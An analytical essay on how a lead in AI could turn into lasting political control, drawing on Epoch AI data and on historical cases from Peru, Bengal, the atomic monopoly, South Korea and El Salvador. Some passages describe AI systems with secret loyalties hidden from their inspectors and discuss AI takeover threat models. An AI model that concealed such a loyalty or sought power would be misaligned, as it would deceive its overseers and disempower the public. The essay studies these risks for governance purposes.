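# How a lead in AI could become lasting political control: crisis routes and gradual routes

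## What a lead in AI is and what it takes to rule

The concentration of power through AI is a topic in AI governance, the study of how societies can direct and restrain AI. The worry is that a government, company or small group with better AI than anyone else could take control of one or more countries and never have to give it up. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that only a few dozen people work on the problem.

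A capability lead is the gap between the best AI that one actor can use and the best that its rivals can use. Political control is the ability to make binding decisions for a population over its resistance. An actor can have a capability lead without political control. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had the top-scoring language model for almost a year after March 2023 but did not govern anyone. Turning a lead into control takes further steps, and a rival, a court or a crowd can block any of them.

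### How large the present leads are

Analysts express a lead in AI in months, in test scores, or by who has access to which models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, is the fullest public source for months and scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming) into one score per model. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Scores drift by a few points as Epoch adds results and refits the index.

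Companies keep closed models on their own servers, while anyone can download and run open-weight models. The gap between the two matters more for politics than most other gaps in AI because it separates the leader from what everyone else, including the leader's opponents, can have. Epoch AI calculated that between January and late May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 ECI points. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed no newer general estimate in late November 2026.

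Four months is a low estimate of the lag. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, meaning that the open model scored higher in at least 5% of resampled data sets. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is about seven months. The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed companies do not always release their best work.

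The lag also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, which bears on power more directly than most skills do, the best open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, found that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, though they warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The lag between countries is similar. Epoch AI found, in data that run to early 2026, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and that the gap had stayed between four and 14 months.

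Leads between individual models are much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Some models took the lead by a difference within the margin of error, so counting only clear changes would lengthen several leads. In many cases, a company's new model also overtook one of its own. Globaia, a dashboard built on Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead passed from one company to another.

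The turnover continued through the autumn. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led. Mantell and Stewart report that by late October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had matched it at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166. The three companies were within 3 points, or less than three months of progress at the usual pace. In November the top two were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

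A model can have the highest overall score and still trail in some fields. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, it also set the record in mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A high score also does not make a model a good employee. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

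Access is harder to measure. Exclusive access means only a few people can use the strongest AI systems, and mild forms of it are already routine. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public 13 days later. Anthropic sells one underlying model both as Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is available to any paying subscriber, and as Mythos 5.2, which is available to organisations that apply through its verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

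Early access can matter even when it is brief. Anthropic let the partners in its Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the model caused the increase. The partners were repairing software, but a list of flaws that nobody else knows about is just as useful to an attacker.

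Public measurement also fails here, because Epoch can only score a model that has enough public test results. If a company or government kept its best system secret, the index would show that developer only as far ahead as its last released model.

### How a short lead could grow

A lead of a few months would probably have to grow before it could give anyone political control. The main argument that it could grow is that AI systems may take over the work of improving AI. As 80,000 Hours describes it, the first project to automate this work could enter a feedback loop, with each generation of systems building a better one faster. Rivals would probably start loops of their own, so the leader would keep a lasting advantage only if the rivals began far enough behind or if its own first jump was large enough.

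Measuring a lead in months can mislead, because the same number of months covers a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. Suppose a leader and its rival both gain 14 points a year and the leader is four months ahead, a gap of a little under 5 points. The leader then automates its research and triples its pace (the tripling is invented for the example). Four months later, the rival reaches the level at which the leader automated and triples its pace too, but by then the gap is 14 points. The lead is still four months, but it is now equal to what used to be a full year of progress. No one knows whether a 14-point gap is enough to overpower anybody.

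Restricting access to the best models could widen a lead even without such acceleration. While companies compete for customers, they have a reason to sell their best models, and rivals can study what is on sale. 80,000 Hours expects that access could become very limited if models grow more dangerous or the market less competitive. Danger is often a good reason to restrict access. For example, there is a clear case for keeping a model that is very good at hacking from the public, but doing so leaves it in the hands of a few people.

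Several things could keep a lead from lasting. The feedback loop may never start, or it may die out and let competitors catch up. Progress may come to depend less on enormous training runs and more on computing power used while a model answers, which more companies could afford. Strong competition would keep making better models available to ordinary people. The record so far favours this more relaxed view, since no model after GPT-4 has stayed at the top of Epoch's index for even 100 days, but it covers only a period in which people still directed the research.

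### From a lead to lasting rule

To turn a lead in AI into lasting rule, an actor would have to do more than acquire power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability of getting one's way despite resistance. It breaks extreme concentration into three components: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that is only rich and ahead in AI has achieved part of the first component, while a junta that falls after two years never achieved the third. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with global outcomes, but the same components apply to a single country.

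A company or country may build a lead in AI gradually, or gain one rapidly through automated research. It may also gain one suddenly by hacking AI systems, giving them hidden loyalties, or seizing control of them through policy or force. An actor that never built a model can therefore gain a lead by taking it from one that did, and governments are well placed to do so. Controlling hardware is another way to gain a lead. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in early 2026, and they say Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Some actors can also get more out of the same AI than others, as a state with a large police force can with a good surveillance model.

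Stead and Hobbs list political, economic, military and "epistemic" forms of disempowerment, the last concerning control over what people know and believe. Their list resembles an older one by the sociologist Michael Mann, who traced social power to four sources: ideological (shaping beliefs and norms), economic (control over production and exchange), military (organised force) and political (the administration of a territory by a state). People who hold one kind of power can often use it to gain another, as when a rich man funds a party, but the kinds are distinct and the attempt can fail. A lead in AI is not one of Mann's sources, so it can bring political control only by giving its holder at least one of these kinds of power. Even then, the holder may be unable to convert that power into another kind, as when a company grows very rich and still loses in court.

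Entrenchment is the component that separates lasting control from a temporary spell of bad government. Regimes have usually ended because the ruler's own circle turned on him, because people withheld their work or obedience, because a foreign power won, or because the ruler died. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could remove each of these threats. Loyal systems could replace the ruling circle, and automation could make the population's labour unnecessary. A self-reinforcing lead could prevent rivals from catching up. Values built into AI systems could outlive the person who chose them. A society might also come to depend on the systems so heavily that it could no longer switch them off. These possibilities are inferred from how past regimes fell. No government has yet entrenched itself by these means, so entrenchment is the component with the least evidence.

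### The check that comes from needing people

Rulers have always been limited by their need for other people to do the work of ruling. The people who carry rifles, process arrest warrants and collect taxes can refuse, stall, leak or resign. Other large undertakings have also needed many people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Leaders of so many people have to persuade them that the work is at least tolerable.

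Taxpayers provide the same check, but more slowly. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from AI companies instead, that reason would weaken, even in a state that still held elections.

Every would-be autocrat has had to win over a coalition of soldiers, officials, judges and intelligence officers. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a call for research from a grant-making organisation, uses the term "coalition substitution" for replacing these people with AI. If most of their posts are automated, individuals lose the chance to object.

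Rulers' need for people to run the state has never guaranteed freedom. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, by 80,000 Hours' count, and human soldiers and clerks keep those governments running. But that need has forced rulers to keep some group satisfied, and the group could withdraw its support. AI labor could shrink the group, possibly to a few engineers and a head of state.

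Hong's results suggest that AI is not close to replacing office workers in general. If models cannot yet meet the standard of a small research institute, they cannot staff a ministry either. But a ruler does not need to replace everyone. The jobs that matter most are those where a refusal to cooperate would stop the whole effort. Some of these, such as sifting intercepted messages or flying drones, involve narrower work than Epoch's tasks.

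Replacing people with AI systems also helps a ruler only if the systems obey him. An AI system has a singular loyalty if it serves one person or small group above the law and all other users. It has a secret loyalty if it also hides this from the people who deploy or inspect it. A legislature could at least forbid an openly loyal system, but a secretly loyal one could spread through ministries and markets while its users believe it is working for them.

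### The crisis-driven route and the gradual route

A route from a lead in AI to political control is crisis-driven if the actor needs an exception to the normal rules, and gradual if not. In a crisis route, the exception may be illegal, as in a coup carried out with automated forces, which the research group Forethought has studied at length, or legal, as when a president declares a state of emergency under a constitutional clause. Either way, the actor needs a shock, real or invented, to provide a reason or an opportunity. Gradual routes consist of ordinary steps, such as a parliament amending a law, an agency signing a contract or a company buying a competitor, none of which looks like a seizure of power on its own.

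How quickly an actor gains its lead is a poor guide to whether it will take a crisis route or a gradual one. A company could gain a lead within weeks and then spend ten years turning it into influence by lawful means, while a government could build a modest lead slowly and use it all in one night. Testing whether an actor needs an exception to the rules also works less well when the actor writes the rules, because a ruler who has changed the constitution may no longer need an exception to do what once required one.

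Real cases often mix the two. A government may take emergency powers in a genuine crisis and then renew them by routine votes, or it may spend years weakening the courts so that nobody can stop it from taking emergency powers later. The fictional scenario in 80,000 Hours' survey begins with an emergency measure and continues gradually. In 2029 an American company automates AI research, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all of the country's AI development under a classified council. The company obtains three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisors. Its influence then grows without anyone breaking a rule. Its systems draft most proposals and evaluate the options, and when the president moves to block a merger, he drops the idea because the council's economic models predict a collapse. By 2035 the executives of the merging companies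 could take over the council by force, but they don't need to.

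## Peru, Bengal and the American atomic monopoly: three earlier leads

Nobody has yet turned a lead in AI into lasting political control, so the closest evidence comes from older leads in weapons and organisation. The standard term for the extreme case is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. The conquerors of Peru and Bengal succeeded with much less because they faced one country at a time and found people there who were willing to help. The United States held a far larger technical lead from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb, but it never gained control of its main rival.

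### Peru

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca town of Cajamarca in November 1532 with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. They had steel swords and armour, four cannons and about a dozen slow-loading guns. The Inca Empire had perhaps 12 to 16 million people.

The empire was already in crisis. In the late 1520s the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir died suddenly, probably in an epidemic, and two other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, fought a civil war over the throne. Atahualpa's generals won it a few months before Pizarro arrived. Most histories blame the deaths on smallpox, which Europeans had brought to the Americas. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions that account, and other scholars have suggested bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes. Whatever the cause, the deaths left the succession open, and the war that followed gave many people reasons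 to welcome an outsider.

Pizarro invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting in the town square and hid his men around it. Atahualpa came with several thousand unarmed attendants and left his army outside the town. The Spaniards opened fire, charged on horseback, killed two or three thousand people and captured Atahualpa. No Spanish soldier died. The army outside fled. Officials across the empire went on obeying Atahualpa, so for months Pizarro could give orders through him.

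Pizarro had Atahualpa killed in July 1533 and took the capital, Cuzco, in November. By then he had fewer than 300 Spaniards with him and, on one estimate, more than 40,000 local allies. The Huanca joined him to get revenge for generations of Inca rule, the Cañari because Atahualpa's troops had massacred them during the civil war, and the Chachapoya because they hoped for independence.

Pizarro had seized the empire within a year, but the Spaniards needed forty years to secure it. They put a young prince, Manco Inca, on the throne, and in 1536 he rebelled and besieged Cuzco for ten months. The Spaniards inside would probably have lost without several thousand Andean allies, including two of Manco's brothers. Manco's successors held out in the mountains until 1572. Spain then kept Peru until the 1820s, almost three centuries after Cajamarca. Supporters of a rival conquistador murdered Pizarro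 in 1541, and the Crown ruled Peru through viceroys from the 1540s.

### Kokotajlo's argument and the replies

Peru became a standard example in debates about AI largely because of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay by the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020). He argued that small forces with modest advantages have sometimes conquered huge territories very quickly. He was answering people who assumed that an AI would need "god-like" technology, making it stronger than the rest of the world combined, to take over. The essay is mainly about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but he also imagines a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, which is closer to the problem of a government or company with a lead in AI.

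Besides Pizarro, Kokotajlo describes Hernán Cortés and Afonso de Albuquerque. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Afonso had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. None of the three had overwhelming technology, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo therefore also credits their skill in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico.

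He attributes the skill to experience, because the Spaniards and Portuguese had done this kind of thing before and their opponents had never faced it. To test his view, he read a nineteenth-century history of the conquests of the Aztecs and Incas and graded his own forecasts in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He learned that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing about the fate of the Aztecs. The Incas let Pizarro past their forts, walked unarmed into his ambush and kept obeying their emperor after his capture. He concluded that horses had been the most important equipment and that hand-held guns had mattered very little.

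In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as persuading people to obey. People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so a claimant can start small, win a battle, gain allies from it and use them in the next one. By his count, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. If he is right, an actor's initial strength is a poor guide to how much power it can gain.

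Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that the essay underrated disease, because epidemics had already broken both American empires and the Spaniards defeated what was left. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his claim might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading more history. He points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. He also argues that even if an epidemic had cut the Incas' strength by 90%, they would still have vastly outnumbered Pizarro's men. The critics answer that a country that loses nine-tenths of its people loses more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its chain of command collapses.

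The dispute is therefore about whether the epidemics only reduced these states' populations or also stopped the states from functioning. The Inca state still functioned in 1532. The two brothers had just fought each other with tens of thousands of soldiers on each side, and people across the Andes obeyed Atahualpa's orders even while he was a prisoner. Mexico is less clear. Cortés controlled the Aztec emperor for months before smallpox arrived, but he then lost the capital and retook it only after the epidemic.

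The objection about native allies is harder to answer. The historian dos Santos attributes the fall of both capitals mainly to Indigenous politics: subject communities resented paying tribute, neighbouring peoples feared conquest, and Inca nobles fought among themselves. One critic, replying to the *predictions questions about conquistadors*, adds that both empires were fairly new and deeply unpopular. The Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, whose politics were more fragmented, and for centuries the Portuguese achieved little in Japan or China. In his talk, Kokotajlo admits he does not know how many similar ventures failed outside the Americas, so his cases cannot give a success rate.

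But local allies cannot be the whole explanation, because neither the Cañari nor the Huanca ended up ruling Peru. Most plausibly, the Incas' subjects were ready to revolt, and the Spaniards' advantages decided who ruled afterwards. This supports a narrower version of Kokotajlo's claim, that a modest lead is dangerous mainly where a state already has many enemies among its own people.

The critic also doubts that "conquest" is the right word, since most people in the Americas lived for generations with little direct Spanish control. Kokotajlo replies that the important moment is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come a century later. In Peru, that moment of entrenchment probably came when Manco's siege of Cuzco failed in 1537, although the last Inca stronghold held out for another 35 years.

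### Bengal

The East India Company, a London trading business, gained power more slowly than Pizarro did. It had run trading posts in India since the early 1600s with the consent of the Mughal emperors and local rulers. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook the town, and in February 1757 he signed a treaty that restored the Company's privileges. The crisis left the Company with an army in Bengal and a reason to want a different nawab.

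Clive found a candidate in Mir Jafar, a senior commander in the nawab's army who had the backing of powerful bankers. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,100 men and eight cannon against about 50,000 men and more than 50 guns. Mir Jafar's troops stood aside, Clive won, and the Company made Mir Jafar nawab. Clive received a personal reward of £234,000.

The Company's lead was mostly organisational. It had disciplined infantry, a fleet and enough credit to pay its soldiers regularly. It had few European troops, and about two-thirds of Clive's men at Plassey were Indian soldiers known as sepoys. Plassey is weak evidence of military superiority because the victory owed so much to treachery. The battle of Buxar in October 1764 is stronger evidence. About 7,000 Company troops beat 40,000 men under the Mughal emperor, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and Mir Qasim, a second nawab whom the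 Company had installed and then fallen out with.

In August 1765 the defeated emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes on his behalf. This was an existing Mughal office, and the emperor kept his throne. The Company left much of the work to Indian officials until 1772, when it took over the administration openly. It had gained control of the revenue of a province of around 30 million people eight years after Plassey, and formal rule after 15. Taxes then paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land, which yielded more taxes. In the loop that people hope for or fear from automated AI research, a lead would likewise produce the means to extend it.

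The British state was slow to take this power away. Parliament began to supervise the Company with the Regulating Act of 1773 and tightened its control over the following decades, but it left the Company in charge of India until the sepoys rebelled in 1857. The Crown took over in November 1858, after the Company had governed for about a century. British rule lasted until 1947, 190 years after Plassey. Indians did not regain self-government when the Company lost its power, which shows that a state can take control from a private company and keep it.

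### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from July 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. But its arsenal was very small. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) lists two weapons for 1945, nine for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. Even these figures overstate the early arsenal. In April 1947 the United States probably had the parts for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. The Strategic Air Command was still struggling to work out how to drop them.

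Hardly anyone knew how weak the American atomic monopoly was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control. "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" he asked, and complained that only a few officials and officers could answer. The government kept the early figures secret until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). During the monopoly, Congress therefore could not properly debate what the country could or should do with its lead.

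The United States did try to put the bomb under international control while it was ahead. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Americans would have given up their own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. It feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly, and in December 1946 it refused to support it. Rivals of any leader that offers to share control may likewise see the offer as a way of locking in the lead.

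Others favoured force, or at least the threat of it. Advocates of preventive war argued that the monopoly would not last, so the United States should strike before the Soviet Union could strike back. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced American planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it offended a powerful ideal of never striking first. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called openly for a war to compel peace. The government disowned his speech, and President Harry Truman publicly rejected preventive war a week later.

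The shortage of weapons is enough to explain American restraint for most of the monopoly. The historian Holloway cites a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, which concluded in May 1949 that even atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. If the committee was right, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage while it was the only nuclear power. Bostrom thinks it may have had one or been in a position to get one. His view has some merit, because the shortage was partly a choice. The country built four bombs in 1947 and 264 in 1950. Technical problems caused some of the delay, but a government set on domination would probably have built them faster.

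More bombs would not have let the United States occupy the Soviet Union, because a bomb can destroy a city but cannot police it or collect its taxes. The United States was sending most of its wartime army home, while Soviet troops stood in the middle of Europe and might have overrun the rest of it in a war. The United States did govern Japan from 1945 to 1952, after using both of its available bombs there, but under conditions that did not hold in the Soviet Union: Japan had already been losing badly, its government surrendered intact, and hundreds of thousands of American troops moved in and ruled through Japanese ministries.

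The influence of domestic politics and principle is harder to judge, because American leaders never had a workable plan for domination to reject. Voters wanted the soldiers home and were unlikely to welcome a new war against a recent ally. Gentile's remark about cryptic leaders suggests that the principle had some force, because people who hide an opinion usually expect it to be held against them. The years just after the monopoly are a better test, because a shortage of weapons cannot explain American restraint in that period. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs, far more than the Soviet Union, and still did not attack. Principle may explain this, but so may the fear of Soviet retaliation, at least against Europe.

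### What carries over to AI

A company or government with the best AI would also need local allies for as long as governing takes many people. It would find them most easily in a country where many officers and officials already hated the people in charge. It might later betray them. After the Aztecs fell, the Spaniards broke their treaties with the peoples who had fought beside them. AI would make such a betrayal easier, because the new ruler could automate the allies' work.

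Pizarro and the Company also ruled through existing offices. This was cheaper than building a new state and made the change of power harder to see. A firm whose systems ran a tax authority or a ministry's planning could gain a similar position while the minister kept his title, as Shah Alam kept his. Contracts for such work are ordinary and mostly harmless, so the risk depends on whether the government could still run the office if the supplier left.

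The difference in knowledge applies less well to AI. Atahualpa had never heard of Cortés, whereas governments can read about AI companies every day and test many of their models. But if a developer kept its strongest system secret, outsiders would have to guess what it could do, as most of Congress had to guess about the bomb.

The conquerors also had a home base that their opponents could not reach, which no AI company has. The Incas could not attack Spain, and the nawab could not send police to the Company's head office in London. An AI company has no army, and its own government can seize its data centres and bank accounts or cut off its electricity. The government is in a stronger position at home, but it faces nuclear-armed rivals abroad, and they might threaten to sabotage an AI project they feared.

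The leads also differed in how long they lasted. The Spaniards kept their advantage in horses and steel for years, and the Company's conquests paid for later ones. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, and Soviet spies helped shorten it. Recent leads of one AI model over another have been far shorter, so whoever held the lead would have to act very fast unless automated research widened it.

The comparison with the bomb is least reassuring about occupation, because AI can do some of the work of governing that bombs cannot, such as watching a population, sorting its records and directing police. Its holder can also use it gradually, without the open act of war that made American leaders hesitate. Bostrom expects that a superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be less likely to hold back than the Americans were, partly because uncertainty deters human organisations and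 they struggle to coordinate. People in control of such a system might hold back for the same reasons the Americans did, but they would face fewer practical obstacles.

Foreign rule in Peru and Bengal also depended throughout on soldiers who could change sides. Manco nearly retook Cuzco, and the sepoys' rebellion ended the Company's rule a century after Plassey. Automated forces would not mutiny over pay, religion or the treatment of their families, but their owner would have to worry about who else could give them orders.

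## Emergency rule in South Korea and El Salvador

A self-coup is the seizure of unlawful powers by someone already in office. A leader can attempt one by declaring a state of emergency, which legally allows a government to suspend ordinary rules for a time, and using it against anyone who could overrule him. An emergency decree suits this purpose because soldiers and officials expect to obey one, and few of them can tell in the first hours whether it is legal.

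President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and had to lift it about six hours later. President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador has governed under a state of emergency since March 2022, with the approval of his legislature and most voters. Neither owed his position to AI, but the two cases show whose cooperation a leader needs for emergency rule and what happens when those people refuse.

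### The night in Seoul

South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. The opposition held 192 of the 300 seats, so Yoon could keep martial law in force only by preventing the members from voting.

On the evening of December 3, Yoon called some of his ministers to his office. He had meant to speak to the nation at about 10 p.m. but waited until enough ministers had arrived for a quorum. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that several of the 11 who came, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, later testified that Yoon told them his decision and did not invite discussion. At 10:27 he declared martial law on television.

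Within minutes, soldiers from a military intelligence unit entered the headquarters of the National Election Commission. Police closed the Assembly's gates at about 10:50. They let members through again shortly after 11, because senior officers doubted that barring them was lawful, but shut the gates completely at 11:37. By then the new martial law command had banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Members who arrived late climbed the fence, as the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, had already done. Thousands of citizens gathered outside, many after the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, appealed for help in a live video.

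Special forces were supposed to arrive by helicopter. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, the operations chief of the command that defends the capital, controlled access to the restricted airspace. He turned down their request three times because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Army headquarters eventually approved it, and the first helicopters landed at about 11:50, roughly forty minutes late.

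The soldiers broke windows and entered the main building at about 12:30 a.m. Parliamentary staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At 1:01 all 190 members in the chamber, 18 of them from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The troops soon began to leave, but Yoon did not give in until about 4:30, when his cabinet lifted the decree.

Several commanders had received orders to stop the vote. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, testified that Yoon told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the members out. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyeong-gi, whose battalion was at the Assembly, testified that his superior gave him such an order and he did not pass it on. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, an officer in the capital's defence command, said he told the troops following him not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

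Officials elsewhere also refused or stalled. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that he did not help after the chief of military counterintelligence read him a list of politicians to arrest. Some counterintelligence officers sent to the election commission's offices delayed on the way and ate instant noodles.

These accounts should be treated with some caution, because officers under investigation had good reason to stress their reluctance, and Yoon denies ordering anyone to drag members out. Haste also hurt the plan, since many soldiers learned their destination only on the way. But the Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, also concluded that the members were able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police held back. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*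 credits the crowds, the parliamentary staff and "some hesitation within the security forces". That hesitation was limited, as prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police officers who took part.

### Yoon's arrest and trials

Yoon's bodyguards obeyed him more than his army did. When investigators came to arrest him in early January 2025, the Presidential Security Service blocked them with barricades, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence* adds that the guards had also practised forming human chains and put up barbed wire. On January 15 the investigators returned in much greater numbers and arrested him after most of the guards stood aside.

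In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year prison sentence for using the guards in this way, denying ministers their right to deliberate and falsifying the martial law proclamation. That sentence is final, but his most serious case is still on appeal. A district court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) gives January 26, 2027 as the date of the appeal verdict. Yoon maintains that he only wanted to warn the opposition to stop abusing its legislative power.

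Another court sentenced him to 30 years for sending drones into North Korea in October 2024 to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law. He is appealing that sentence too, and his lawyers say the flights were a response to trash-carrying balloons from North Korea.

Yoon has won at least one case. On November 26, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal on perjury charges, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026). He had testified that he always intended to hold a cabinet meeting. Prosecutors argued that he first called only six ministers and added six more after Han advised him to.

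### El Salvador

Bukele removed the main legal check on his power almost a year before he declared an emergency. On May 1, 2021, a new Legislative Assembly, in which his party and its allies had a two-thirds majority, dismissed the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and the attorney general. It appointed replacements the same night. In August it passed a law that forced out judges who were over 60 or had served for 30 years, about a third of the judiciary. The new constitutional judges ruled in September that a president could serve two terms in a row, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid it.

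The emergency began after gangs killed more than 80 people over a few days in March 2022. Amaya's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* attributes the killings to the collapse of a truce that journalists had uncovered between the government and the gangs. Bukele's government has denied making such a deal. On March 27 the Assembly suspended several constitutional rights for 30 days. The current decree still suspends detainees' right to a legal defence, the 72-hour limit on holding them before they see a judge, and the privacy of letters and telecommunications.

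The constitution lets the Assembly extend such a suspension by a new decree if the original circumstances continue, and the Assembly has done so every month. On November 24, 2026, it approved the 57th extension, to December 26, by 57 votes to one, as Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) reports. It waived the normal procedure at the request of the ruling party's leader in the Assembly.

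The government's reasons for the emergency have changed. In 2022 it pointed to dozens of murders. According to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026), it now cites encrypted messages, extortion and attempts to recruit minors, while claiming 1,377 days without a homicide since Bukele took office. This makes it hard to say what would end the emergency, because the government can cite gang activity as a reason to keep its powers and a lack of activity as evidence that they are working.

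The government says the police and army have arrested more than 93,694 people, about 1.5% of the population. Infobae's *Con más de 10,000 pandilleros condenados, El Salvador extiende por 56.ª vez* (2026) gives the attorney general's figure of 10,561 convictions between May 2021 and mid-October 2026. The November decree puts the number above 12,500, which is still less than one conviction for every seven arrests. The attorney general says 98% of defendants who received a verdict were found guilty, but that rate is weak evidence of guilt when defendants have weakened rights and the president's allies chose the top judges. Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a legal aid group, has counted at least 592 deaths in custody and says 94% of the dead did not fit the profile of a gang member.

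Most Salvadorans nevertheless support Bukele. He won about 85% of the vote in February 2024, and polls have usually put his approval above 80%. Much of this support is probably sincere, because gangs had robbed and killed people in poor neighbourhoods for decades. Murders had already fallen sharply before the emergency, but they fell further under it, and people could again walk through areas that gangs used to control. Fear may inflate the polls somewhat. In a 2025 survey by a Jesuit university in San Salvador, more than half of respondents thought that somebody who criticised the government could suffer for it.

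Bukele's party used its majority to change the constitution. In January 2025 the Assembly abolished the rule that a newly elected legislature had to confirm any amendment. On July 31 it used the faster procedure to end all limits on presidential re-election, lengthen the term from five years to six, and move the next presidential election from 2029 to 2027.

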